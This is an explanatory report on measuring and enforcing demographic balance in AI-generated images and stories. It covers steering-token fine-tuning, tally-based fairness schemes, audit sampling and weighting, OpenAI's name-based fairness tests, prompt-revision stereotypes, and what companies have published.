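Some researchers want language models to make the random choice themselves. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, String Seed of Thought, by Misaki and Akiba, in which the model writes a string of random characters and then derives its choice from the string. It argues that the steps from string to choice are opaque and hard to trust. A company that runs its own product has little need for this method, since its software can generate a random number.

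### Training the odds into the model

A developer can also retrain a model until its odds of representing each group match the target. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, using a special marker, called a steering token, for each group. The model first produces a marker and then a response that matches it.

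The training score has two parts. One penalises the gap between the markers' probabilities and the target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The other rewards responses that fit their marker, so that the "woman" marker leads to a woman. When someone uses the model, the system draws a marker according to the trained probabilities and the model continues from there, so it needs no record of earlier responses.

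Jiang and colleagues asked models for the gender of a person in various UK and US jobs, 100 times per job. They also tested race and sentiment. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For gender, an error of 0.30 means women's share missed the target by 30 percentage points on average.

| Method | US jobs, even target | US jobs, workforce target | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
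| No change | 0.306 | 0.130 | 0.267 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.409 | 0.231 | 0.311 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples | 0.051 | 0.247 | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.333 |
| Steering tokens | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.085 |

Stating the target made the results worse, as the dice experiments suggested it would. Steering tokens did best overall. They came close to the best possible score on the even target, since with 100 responses per job, even a perfect 50–50 draw would have an average error of about 0.04 by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning did just as well on the even target but much worse on the workforce target.

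Direct preference optimisation is a common way to train models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. With this method, all four models in the study had an error of 0.500 on both even gender targets, meaning that each model gave only one gender for every job. This happened even though half of the preferred answers in their training data were women. Jiang and colleagues explain that the technique pushes a model towards a single best response. That may not fully explain the result, because perfectly balanced preferences should in principle cancel out. Unstable training could also have pushed each model towards one gender.

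Steering tokens did not bring the same improvement to stories. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B for a story about a day in the life of someone in each US job, the error against an even target was 0.38 both before and after training, which corresponds to an average split of 88–12. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a model's associations between jobs and genders are harder to override in long texts. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model from another firm can't use it.

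For pictures, adding a random attribute to the prompt is therefore the simpler remedy. It requires no retraining, and a developer can change the target quickly. With either approach, 12.5% of users who ask for four pictures will still see only one gender, because each picture is drawn independently.

### Keeping a tally

A system that keeps a record can compensate for its earlier pictures. In *FairGen*, Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025) object to independent draws because the resulting mix varies so much in small sets. Their method groups similar prompts and records the past mix for each group. If its pictures of programmers have mostly shown men, the system steers the next one towards a woman during the middle quarter of the image generator's noise-removal steps.

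FairGen reduced Stable Diffusion 2's gender bias score by 68.5%, from 0.734 to 0.231, on Kang and colleagues' new benchmark. Randomly adding a gender to the prompt reduced it only to 0.508. The published formula could not give a score above 0.5 for an even target, so the scores are best treated as relative. The test also suited a method with a memory, because it used only ten pictures per prompt. In a set that small, choosing each picture's gender at random with even odds, without tracking earlier pictures, would miss an even split by about 12 percentage points on average.

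Showing a model its history has mixed results. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked digits fairly evenly when each request included all its earlier picks, but not when it included only the last one. In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) had GLM-4 make each new picture of a successful person different from the earlier ones. After 80 pictures, it had covered fewer than 40% of the possible pairings of traits such as gender and occupation.

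Cheng and colleagues therefore put the record in separate software, which takes over only when a group has been absent for too long. They define fairness over the sequence of pictures that a product delivers to all its users. Their weakest definition requires every group to appear eventually, a stronger one requires each group to keep reappearing, and the strongest limits how long a group can be absent. With a limit of 50, every group must appear at least once in any 50 consecutive pictures.

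They call this fairness "conditional" because it applies to one subject at a time, such as successful business leaders, and pictures of other subjects don't count. In their tests of ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, both genders met a limit of about five for successful business leaders. For poor people, the limit had to be between 13 and 20, so women were missing from as many as 19 pictures in a row.

### How the countdowns work

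The software by Cheng and colleagues gives each group a countdown that starts at the limit. For every request, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model checks whether the prompt concerns the chosen subject and leaves the group open. If not, the product responds as usual and the countdowns stay the same.
2. The software checks whether time is running out. If three groups each have three pictures left, for example, all the remaining places are taken. It picks one of those groups at random and adds an instruction to the prompt to depict it.
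3. The image generator draws the picture and the user receives it.
4. Another program labels the person in the picture. That group's countdown returns to the limit, and every other countdown falls by one.

Their worked example has four groups (Asian, Caucasian, African American and Latino) and a limit of 50. A request for a cook has no effect because the limit applies only to business leaders. The next 47 requests are for a business leader, and all of them produce Asian people. The Asian countdown is then at 50 and the other three are at 3, so the software forces a Caucasian leader in the 48th picture, a Latino one in the 49th and an African American one in the 50th. All four groups have now met the limit, and the generator can draw Asian leaders again until the next deadline.

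If the generator's habits never change, this cycle repeats every 50 pictures, with 47 Asian leaders and one from each of the other groups. The resulting mix is 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%. Cheng and colleagues prove that it can't get any worse. With *n* groups and a limit of *β*, each group must have at least 1/*β* of the pictures, which leaves at most 1 − (*n* − 1)/*β* for the most common one. The difference between the two is

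largest gap between two groups' shares = 1 − *n*/*β*

For four groups and a limit of 50, that is 1 − 4/50 = 0.92, or 92 percentage points. A shorter limit gives a stronger guarantee but requires more intervention.

| Limit | Most lopsided mix allowed | Pictures forced if the generator always draws one group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94–2–2–2 | 6% |
| 10 | 70–10–10–10 | 30% |
| 5 | 40–20–20–20 | 60% |
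| 4 | 25–25–25–25 | 75% |

At a limit of 4, the groups have to take turns in a fixed order. Cheng and colleagues consider this approach but prefer to interfere as little as possible.

The guarantee prevents long absences but does little for the overall mix. A stateless system that drew the four groups with equal odds would produce a far better mix, and a group that had just appeared would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being absent from the next 50 pictures. The countdowns are most useful when a developer wants to leave a skewed generator mostly alone but never let a group disappear. If a stateless system drew a group 2% of the time, that group would be missing from about 36% of all sets of 50 pictures, while countdowns would ensure that it appeared in every set.

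That promise depends on the software labelling every picture correctly and the generator following every instruction. If the software mistakes an Asian leader for a Latino one, the Latino countdown restarts even though no Latino person has appeared. Cheng and colleagues show a set of GLM-4's pictures of overweight people that is visibly more varied with the countdowns than without them, but they don't report how often the software met its deadlines.

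The published procedure can also miss a deadline when the groups have different limits. Suppose the limits are 50, 10, 10 and 9, and the generator draws only the first group. After eight pictures, the other three countdowns are at 2, 2 and 1. Because two groups have two pictures left, the software forces one of them, and the most urgent group misses its deadline. Forcing the most urgent group first, and starting one picture earlier, would fix this.

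### When strangers decide what a user gets

With a shared tally, what earlier users received affects what the next user gets. In the worked example, the user who makes the 48th request for a business leader receives a Caucasian one because of what 47 other people received. Someone who made the same request a minute earlier would have received whatever the generator produced by default.

The objection that this is unfair is weaker than the practical ones, because the users left the choice open and a random number is as unrelated to them as a stranger's request is. A user who wants a particular group can ask for it, and the software by Cheng and colleagues does not change such prompts.

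A shared tally doesn't help individual users much. Suppose a product alternates strictly between women and men across all its users. One person's four requests will be scattered among thousands of others, so the gender each one gets is practically a coin toss. The chance that all four pictures show the same gender is still about 12.5%. The tally makes the overall split more exact, but that split was already within a tenth of a percentage point of half.

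A shared tally can also count pictures that users discard. If a user keeps generating pictures until a man appears, each rejected picture of a woman still resets the countdown. Someone could exploit this by sending a burst of automated requests as a deadline approached and discarding the forced pictures. Everyone else would then see only the group that the generator favours.

Another drawback of FairGen is that it has to store numerical summaries of users' prompts, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge may breach some privacy terms. They suggest adding noise to the summaries but leave the details to later work.

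Keeping a separate tally for each user would deal with several of these problems. The product could choose the first firefighter's gender at random, give the second the other gender, and repeat this for each later pair. Anyone who asked for four pictures would see two women and two men, whatever other users had requested. For people who asked only once, the gender would be an independent random choice, so the overall mix would stay close to even. The product would have to remember what each user had asked for, but many chatbots already keep a user's conversation, and the tally could cover only that conversation.

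Such a tally would work poorly for a group with a target of 2%. Most users would never ask for enough pictures to be due one showing that group, so whether they saw one would still depend on chance.

### When a product can enforce the delivered mix

Some requirements for the delivered mix are impossible to meet. After one picture of one person, the share of women is either 0% or 100%, so no system could keep it between 45% and 55% from the start. Cano and colleagues prove that response number *t* can change the running share by at most 1/*t*. The tenth picture can move it by up to 10 percentage points, and the thousandth by up to a tenth of a point.

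Corrections are therefore much easier early on. If a product has already delivered 930 men and 70 women, it would have to draw 860 women in a row to bring the total back to even. A developer who discovers an old skew would do better to start a new count than to make up for the past, because such a run would poorly serve everyone who asked for a firefighter during it.

Cano and colleagues also find that enforcement is always possible if the permitted range after *t* responses extends at least 1/*t* on either side of a fixed target. For an even split between women and men, the narrowest such range allows any share after the first picture, 40% to 60% after ten, and 49% to 51% after 100. The system can stay within this range by drawing a woman whenever women's share so far is at or below the target, and a man otherwise. If it instead drew each picture independently with even odds, women's share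 would be outside the range about 34% of the time after ten pictures and 76% after 100.

For the expected share, the system can use the same probability for every response and ignore the past, as long as that probability lies within the permitted range at every step. A stateless system can therefore guarantee the expected mix, but a tight guarantee about the delivered mix requires a record of past responses.

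These rules take no account of how often the software interferes. Cano and colleagues describe others that interfere as little as possible, but the developer must know the unmodified system's probabilities in advance. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, mention the same limitation of their own enforcement tools. This limitation is serious for image generators. Balestri found that changing a word or two can transform the mix, so a developer would need a separate estimate for practically every wording.

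Monitoring the mix is easier than enforcing it. The monitors that Henzinger and colleagues built only raise a warning and don't need to know the system's probabilities. In tests on simulated bank loans and college admissions, they took less than a millisecond to process each new decision. A developer could combine such a monitor with random attributes. The part of the product that answers users would still keep no record of its other responses, while a separate count would show whether the odds of each attribute needed adjusting, perhaps once a week. Other people's requests would then affect a user only through a small change in those odds.

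## Which responses should an audit sample?

An auditor who wants to know which people a product depicts must decide whose requests to imitate. A product can pass a user-level audit, which follows particular users, and fail a system-level audit, which covers everything the product delivers, or the reverse.

| | User-level audit | System-level audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it samples | Responses to the same prompts from different users | Responses from the whole product, with its refusals and revised prompts |
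| What it can detect | Different mixes or portrayals for different users | A skewed total, and sometimes the part of the product that causes it |
| What it can miss | A skew that is the same for everyone | Users who each see only one group |
| What outsiders can do | Set up test accounts or ask volunteers for their conversations | Send their own prompts and record the results |
| What only the provider can do | Compare real users on a large scale | Count how often people send each prompt |

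### An even total with one-sided users

If a product chose each firefighter's gender by the user's account number, the total would be even, but each user would see only women or only men. Comparing users with each other would not reveal the skew in a product that gives all of them 93% men.

Ordinary product features, such as Adobe's use of location in Firefly, could produce the first pattern. A chatbot with memory might store the fact that a user's daughter is a firefighter and draw female firefighters for that user from then on. A user might also have saved a general instruction, perhaps to show people of their own ethnicity, and forgotten it.

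Users do not always know what a chatbot remembers. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) describes a 20-person study of how ChatGPT personalises software work. Fifteen participants knew that information could carry over between conversations, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory, which saves details about the user, or Temporary Chat.

For two groups, a simple equation separates the variety each user sees from the differences between users. Let *p*ᵤ be the share of women in the pictures that user *u* receives, and let *p* be the share in all pictures. If the averages give each user a weight equal to their share of the requests, then

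*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*ᵤ) + variance of *p*ᵤ

The left side is 0.25 whenever the total is evenly split. The first term on the right measures variety within users' own pictures, and the second measures how much users differ.

| What users receive | Variety within users | Differences between users | Two pictures for one user show the same gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets an even mix | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
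| Half get 90% women, half get 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 82% |
| Half get only women, half get only men | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

One picture from each of 1,000 users would show about 500 women in all three cases, so the auditor could not tell the cases apart. Two pictures from each user would be enough if the product generates each picture independently. The auditor would only have to count how often a user's two pictures matched.

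Showing different users different characters is not always a fault. A girl and her brother who ask for adventure stories may each like a lead of their own gender. But if the aim is for boys to read about brave girls too, a product that matches the lead to each child's gender fails, even if half of all its leads are girls. It also matters whether users chose the matching or the product guessed what they wanted.

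### Comparing users by name

In 2024, OpenAI published a study of first-person fairness, its term for fairness towards the person using a chatbot. Its researchers compared ChatGPT's responses to the same requests from users with different names, because names often suggest a gender or an ethnicity. They used a second language model to look for differences. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the study covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks in nine domains, and six language models.

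OpenAI found that users' names made no difference to the overall quality of responses. Where a name did change the response, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. But in stories, the chatbot tended to give the main character the gender suggested by the user's name. Male and female characters could therefore balance across all users even if each user saw mostly one gender. A test for harmful stereotypes would mostly miss this pattern, because giving a user called Ashley a story with a heroine isn't harmful.

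Ashley can't tell from her own conversation whether her name mattered. She would need to see what the chatbot would have written for Brian, and even then any difference might be due to chance. If harmful stereotypes appeared in 2% of responses to users with women's names and 1% of responses to users with men's names, an auditor would need about 2,300 responses for each set of names to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

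OpenAI has replaced the models it studied in 2024 but still runs a version of the test, described in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. In each conversation, the user first gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o then rates harmful differences between the responses to men's and women's names. The test uses more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses to them.

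GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, where lower is better. The three earlier models listed scored between 0.0088 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) and 0.0128 (GPT-5.1 Thinking). OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 roughly level with them, so the scores show no clear trend. OpenAI ran the test again for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. These later tests compare only men's and women's names, but the 2024 study also examined race and ethnicity.

A chatbot can also learn about its user in ways other than a name. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several. Only 1 of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference between types of user when the name was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). When users stated their gender, ethnicity or age in their own message, 20 of 24 comparisons did. One possible explanation in the paper is that the model takes such a statement as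 a request for personalised answers.

A chatbot could therefore pass a test based on names and still treat users differently once they describe themselves. That result may not carry over to stories, because the paper's only open-ended task showed few differences. OpenAI's current test puts the name in the user's message, where it may have more influence than in the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that information other than names probably affects responses too. A test that begins with a greeting leaves out anything a chatbot has saved from earlier conversations.

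### Tracing a stereotype to the revised prompt

A system-level audit can examine the stages inside a product as well as its final pictures. One stage is prompt revision, in which a language model often expands or translates the user's prompt. Most users can't turn this step off, and the product's website usually doesn't show them the revised prompt. An auditor who sees only the picture can't tell whether a stereotype came from the revision or the image generator.

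In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined the revision step in DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", covering 14 subjects from housing to policing. They paired each situation with 31 combinations of language and place. For example, one version asked, in Italian, for a living room in Italy. With the original 280, that made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

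The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the revised prompt. A program turned each revised prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the versions with and without a place, so 0 means no measured difference. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, while Finnish prompts about Finland scored as high as 0.47.

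Urman and colleagues point out that a high score is not in itself a fault, since a request for a Finnish living room should get a different result. The contrast suggests that the systems' default living room is closer to an American one. Language may partly explain this, because the prompts about the United States and the prompts that named no place were both in English.

The next question was whether the revisions reduced each place to a few familiar words. They added "snow", "pine" and "birch" to prompts about Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics. They added "alps", "chalet" and "fondue" to Swiss prompts, and "pyramid" and "sphinx" to Egyptian ones. At least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the revised Swiss and Nordic prompts.

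This applies a population criterion to scenery. A snowy street in Helsinki is a good picture of Finland, and the model is at fault only if it puts snow in its pictures of the country whatever the user asks for.

The researchers' ranking of places is less secure than their lists of words. Their "flattening" score averages two figures, the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to a place and the share of prompts that contain one of its top ten words. They intend a place to score high only if both figures are high, but a simple average lets a high figure make up for a low one. A place with 20% and 90% scores 0.55, while a place with 50% and 50% scores 0.50. A geometric mean, which penalises such an imbalance, would give the first place 0.42 and the second 0.50. Swiss and Nordic places ranked highest even though only 15% to 22% of their added vocabulary was distinctive, so another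 formula might have ranked them lower.

Places whose revised prompts changed most also tended to have pictures that changed most. This does not prove that the revisions changed the pictures, because an image generator might associate Australia with kangaroos without any help. Urman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment:

1. They took the original prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English, and the versions that GPT-Image's revision step had produced.
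2. They gave both versions to two image generators that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept all other settings the same.
3. A program described every picture in words, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

Each generator's biases affected both sets of pictures, so any consistent difference between the sets came from the revised wording. The average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2 Dev. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the revised prompts, and so did pubs and cobblestones for the British pictures.

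India was a partial exception, because the generators drew bindis and dhotis even when given the original prompts. The revisions added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Dropping the revision step would therefore remove only some of the Indian stereotypes.

The experiment tested only one product's prompt revisions, for four English-speaking places. A smaller study of Switzerland, in three languages, had results in the same direction. The experiment ran the revised prompts through two substitute generators, and the product's own image model might respond to them more or less strongly.

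Urman and colleagues measured how the pictures portrayed places and did not count women and men, though they suggest using the same method to study gender. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) comes closer to the question of who appears. It finds that default system prompts contribute to demographic bias in image generators that contain a language model. Removing the default prompt reduced the bias, but FairPro, a method that adapts the instructions to each request, reduced it further and more consistently.

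### Refusals and other choices that change the verdict

The prompt-revision audit also recorded refusals. Urman and colleagues retried a refused prompt up to five times before counting it as blocked. DALL·E 3 blocked 152 of the 8,960 prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 blocked 105, and Imagen 4 blocked none. The blocked prompts were disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian places. Users who gave up after the first refusal would have been blocked more often than these counts suggest.

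How an auditor handles refusals can change the comparison between groups. Suppose users ask a chatbot for 100 stories about Muslim women and 100 about Christian women. The chatbot refuses 40 of the requests about Muslim women and none about Christian women. Stereotypes appear in 6 of the 60 stories about Muslim women and 10 of the 100 about Christian women. If the auditor drops the refusals, both groups have a stereotype rate of 10%. If the auditor counts each refusal as a harmless response, the rate for Muslim women falls to 6%, and the chatbot seems to treat them better. Neither rate accounts for the 40 requests that produced no story, so the auditor has to report the refusal rate separately.

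Khorramrouz and Levy found that language models' safety filters refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion involved. Vladimirova and colleagues, who cite this finding, ran their own test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and collected 3,200 responses, 200 for each combination of demographic group and prompt type. No group's refusal rate exceeded 0.125%, so refusals hardly mattered compared with the type of prompt.

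| Type of prompt | Highest rate of stereotyped keywords in any group |
|---|---|
| Story continuation | 23% |
| Workplace incident | 13% |
| Job applicant | 6.5% |
| Human-resources memo | 4% |

With 200 responses, a rate of 4% has a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%, so the memo prompts passed the 5% threshold only narrowly and could easily fail a repeat. The difference between memos and stories is far too large to be due to chance. When the researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed only the random seed, the highest rate for any group moved between 9.4% and 12.5%. Making the model's word choices more random raised the rate slightly.

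An audit's results also depend on how responses are scored. A list of stereotyped keywords can't catch a story in which the female engineer keeps asking a man for help, but a human rater might. Raters disagree, though, and Vladimirova and colleagues note that ratings vary with the raters' backgrounds and instructions.

The researchers propose that anyone who publishes a fairness result attach a "Fairness Card", a short document that records the prompts, settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals. For a commercial product, the card would also state how the product differs from the underlying model. This would let readers see why two audits disagree. The researchers concede that it would not stop a company from choosing prompts that make its product look good.

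### Weighting prompts by how often people send them

An audit with many prompts has to combine the results somehow. If *r*(*x*) is the rate of some outcome for prompt *x*, and *w*(*x*) is the weight that the auditor gives the prompt, then

overall rate = Σ *w*(*x*) × *r*(*x*)

Outsiders usually give every prompt the same weight because they don't know what people ask for. The provider can weight each prompt by its share of real requests. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one group had the highest rate in the table for each of the four prompt types. Its overall rate would be 11.6% with equal weights, 5.9% if users asked for nine memos for every story and nothing else, and 21.1% if they asked for nine stories for every memo.

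The prompt-revision audit has 20 situations for each of its 14 subjects, so immigration counts as much as leisure. This design is sensible for finding faults in many areas, but it doesn't estimate how often a typical user encounters one.

OpenAI divides the results of its name test by 10 before publishing them, because it considers the test prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic. GPT-5.5's published score of 0.0112 was therefore 0.112 on the test itself. Dividing by 10 may not suit every model. OpenAI picked the prompts because GPT-4o-mini did badly on them, and a newer model may have different weaknesses. If a newer model's bias on those prompts were only three times its bias in ordinary use, dividing by 10 would make it look less biased than it is.

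Google DeepMind took some of the prompts for testing the quality of an image generator from popular uses of two earlier models, according to the model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). A company could also use records of real requests to choose prompts for a demographic audit.

Weighting responses by traffic also has drawbacks. A prompt that only a small community sends will hardly affect the total, however badly the product handles it. Traffic also depends on the product's past behaviour. Someone who keeps getting male firefighters may start typing "female firefighter", and the records will then contain fewer prompts that leave gender open and more pictures of women. Finally, weighting by traffic counts a discarded draft as much as a picture on a poster that thousands of people see.

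### Privacy and access

Outside auditors can't read users' conversations, and most users would not want them to. Auditors can create test accounts with different names, locations and saved memories, but a new account has none of the history that a real user builds over years. They can also ask volunteers to share their conversations, although people who agree may use the product differently from those who refuse.

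The provider has the conversations but often doesn't know its users' gender or ethnicity. Asking everyone would create a sensitive record that could leak or be misused. OpenAI's method uses names instead, and has a second language model compare the responses so that researchers don't need to read private chats. But some users' names suggest the wrong gender or ethnicity, and many users never give a name.

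Companies also control how much outsiders can see of how a product works. Urman and colleagues could study their three systems only because programmers who connect to them directly receive the revised prompts. The researchers had planned to include a system from Elon Musk's company xAI, but xAI withdrew access to its revised prompts, so all three systems in the audit come from OpenAI and Google.

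The company that built the model may not be the one that runs the product. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) separate the obligations of system providers from those of system deployers. They argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a system with so many uses, but that we can specify what each company should do to pursue fairness. For instance, a firm that builds a storytelling app for schools on someone else's model writes its own hidden instructions and knows what the pupils ask for. The provider could not audit that app properly without the firm's help.

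If a provider can't release its data, Vladimirova and colleagues suggest that it should explain why, say who had access and describe how it protected users' privacy. It might publish only totals, hide very small counts or let auditors work on the data in a secure setting. Hiding small counts is a problem here because the groups most at risk of disappearing have the smallest counts. If a provider hides every count below ten, readers can't tell a group that appeared eight times in 400 pictures from one that never appeared.

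A provider could also publish the rough share of requests in each category, such as jobs, families or historical scenes. Outsiders could then weight their tests by these shares without seeing anyone's conversation. This would improve estimates of the overall mix of responses, but it would not show whether different users get different mixes.

### What companies have published

OpenAI published demographic results for its image generator in March 2025. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its September 2026 card for Images 2.5 include no such results. Both cards report tests of whether prompts designed to produce prohibited images succeed, and OpenAI warns in both that these prompts are unlike ordinary requests.

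The April card does show that the mode a user selects can matter a lot. In standard mode, 22.0% of the images generated from these hostile prompts broke OpenAI's rules before any filtering. In "thinking" mode, where the product reasons about a request before drawing, only 6.7% did, because OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. A product that reinterprets requests in one mode may also depict different people in that mode, so an auditor would have to sample both.

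The September card describes checks on the prompt, on any picture the user supplies and on the finished image. With the hostile prompts, these checks stopped 21.9% of images from one model and 19.2% from the other. OpenAI reports these results by type of violation, such as sexual or hateful content, but not by who appears in the pictures, so readers can't tell whether the checks block harmless pictures of some groups more often than others.

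OpenAI's recent public evidence on fairness thus concerns how its chatbots treat users with different names, not who appears in its pictures.

Google DeepMind writes on the product page for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image that it conducts "red teaming and evaluations on content safety, including child safety, and representation". (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.) The February 2026 model card has detailed scores for visual quality, character editing and other capabilities, with comparisons to rival products, but no figures on representation. For more on ethics and safety, Google DeepMind refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, which the image generator is based on.

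Disclosure for text models is also uneven. Vladimirova and colleagues reviewed several technical reports and found that those for Mixtral and GPT-5 mention results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, while DeepSeek's has little or no explicit discussion of bias.

A company may run tests without publishing the results. Google's product page indicates that the company evaluates representation, and OpenAI may have continued to measure its image generators' mix privately. But without published results, outsiders who want to know whether the mix has changed since March 2025 have to run their own tests and guess what people ask for.
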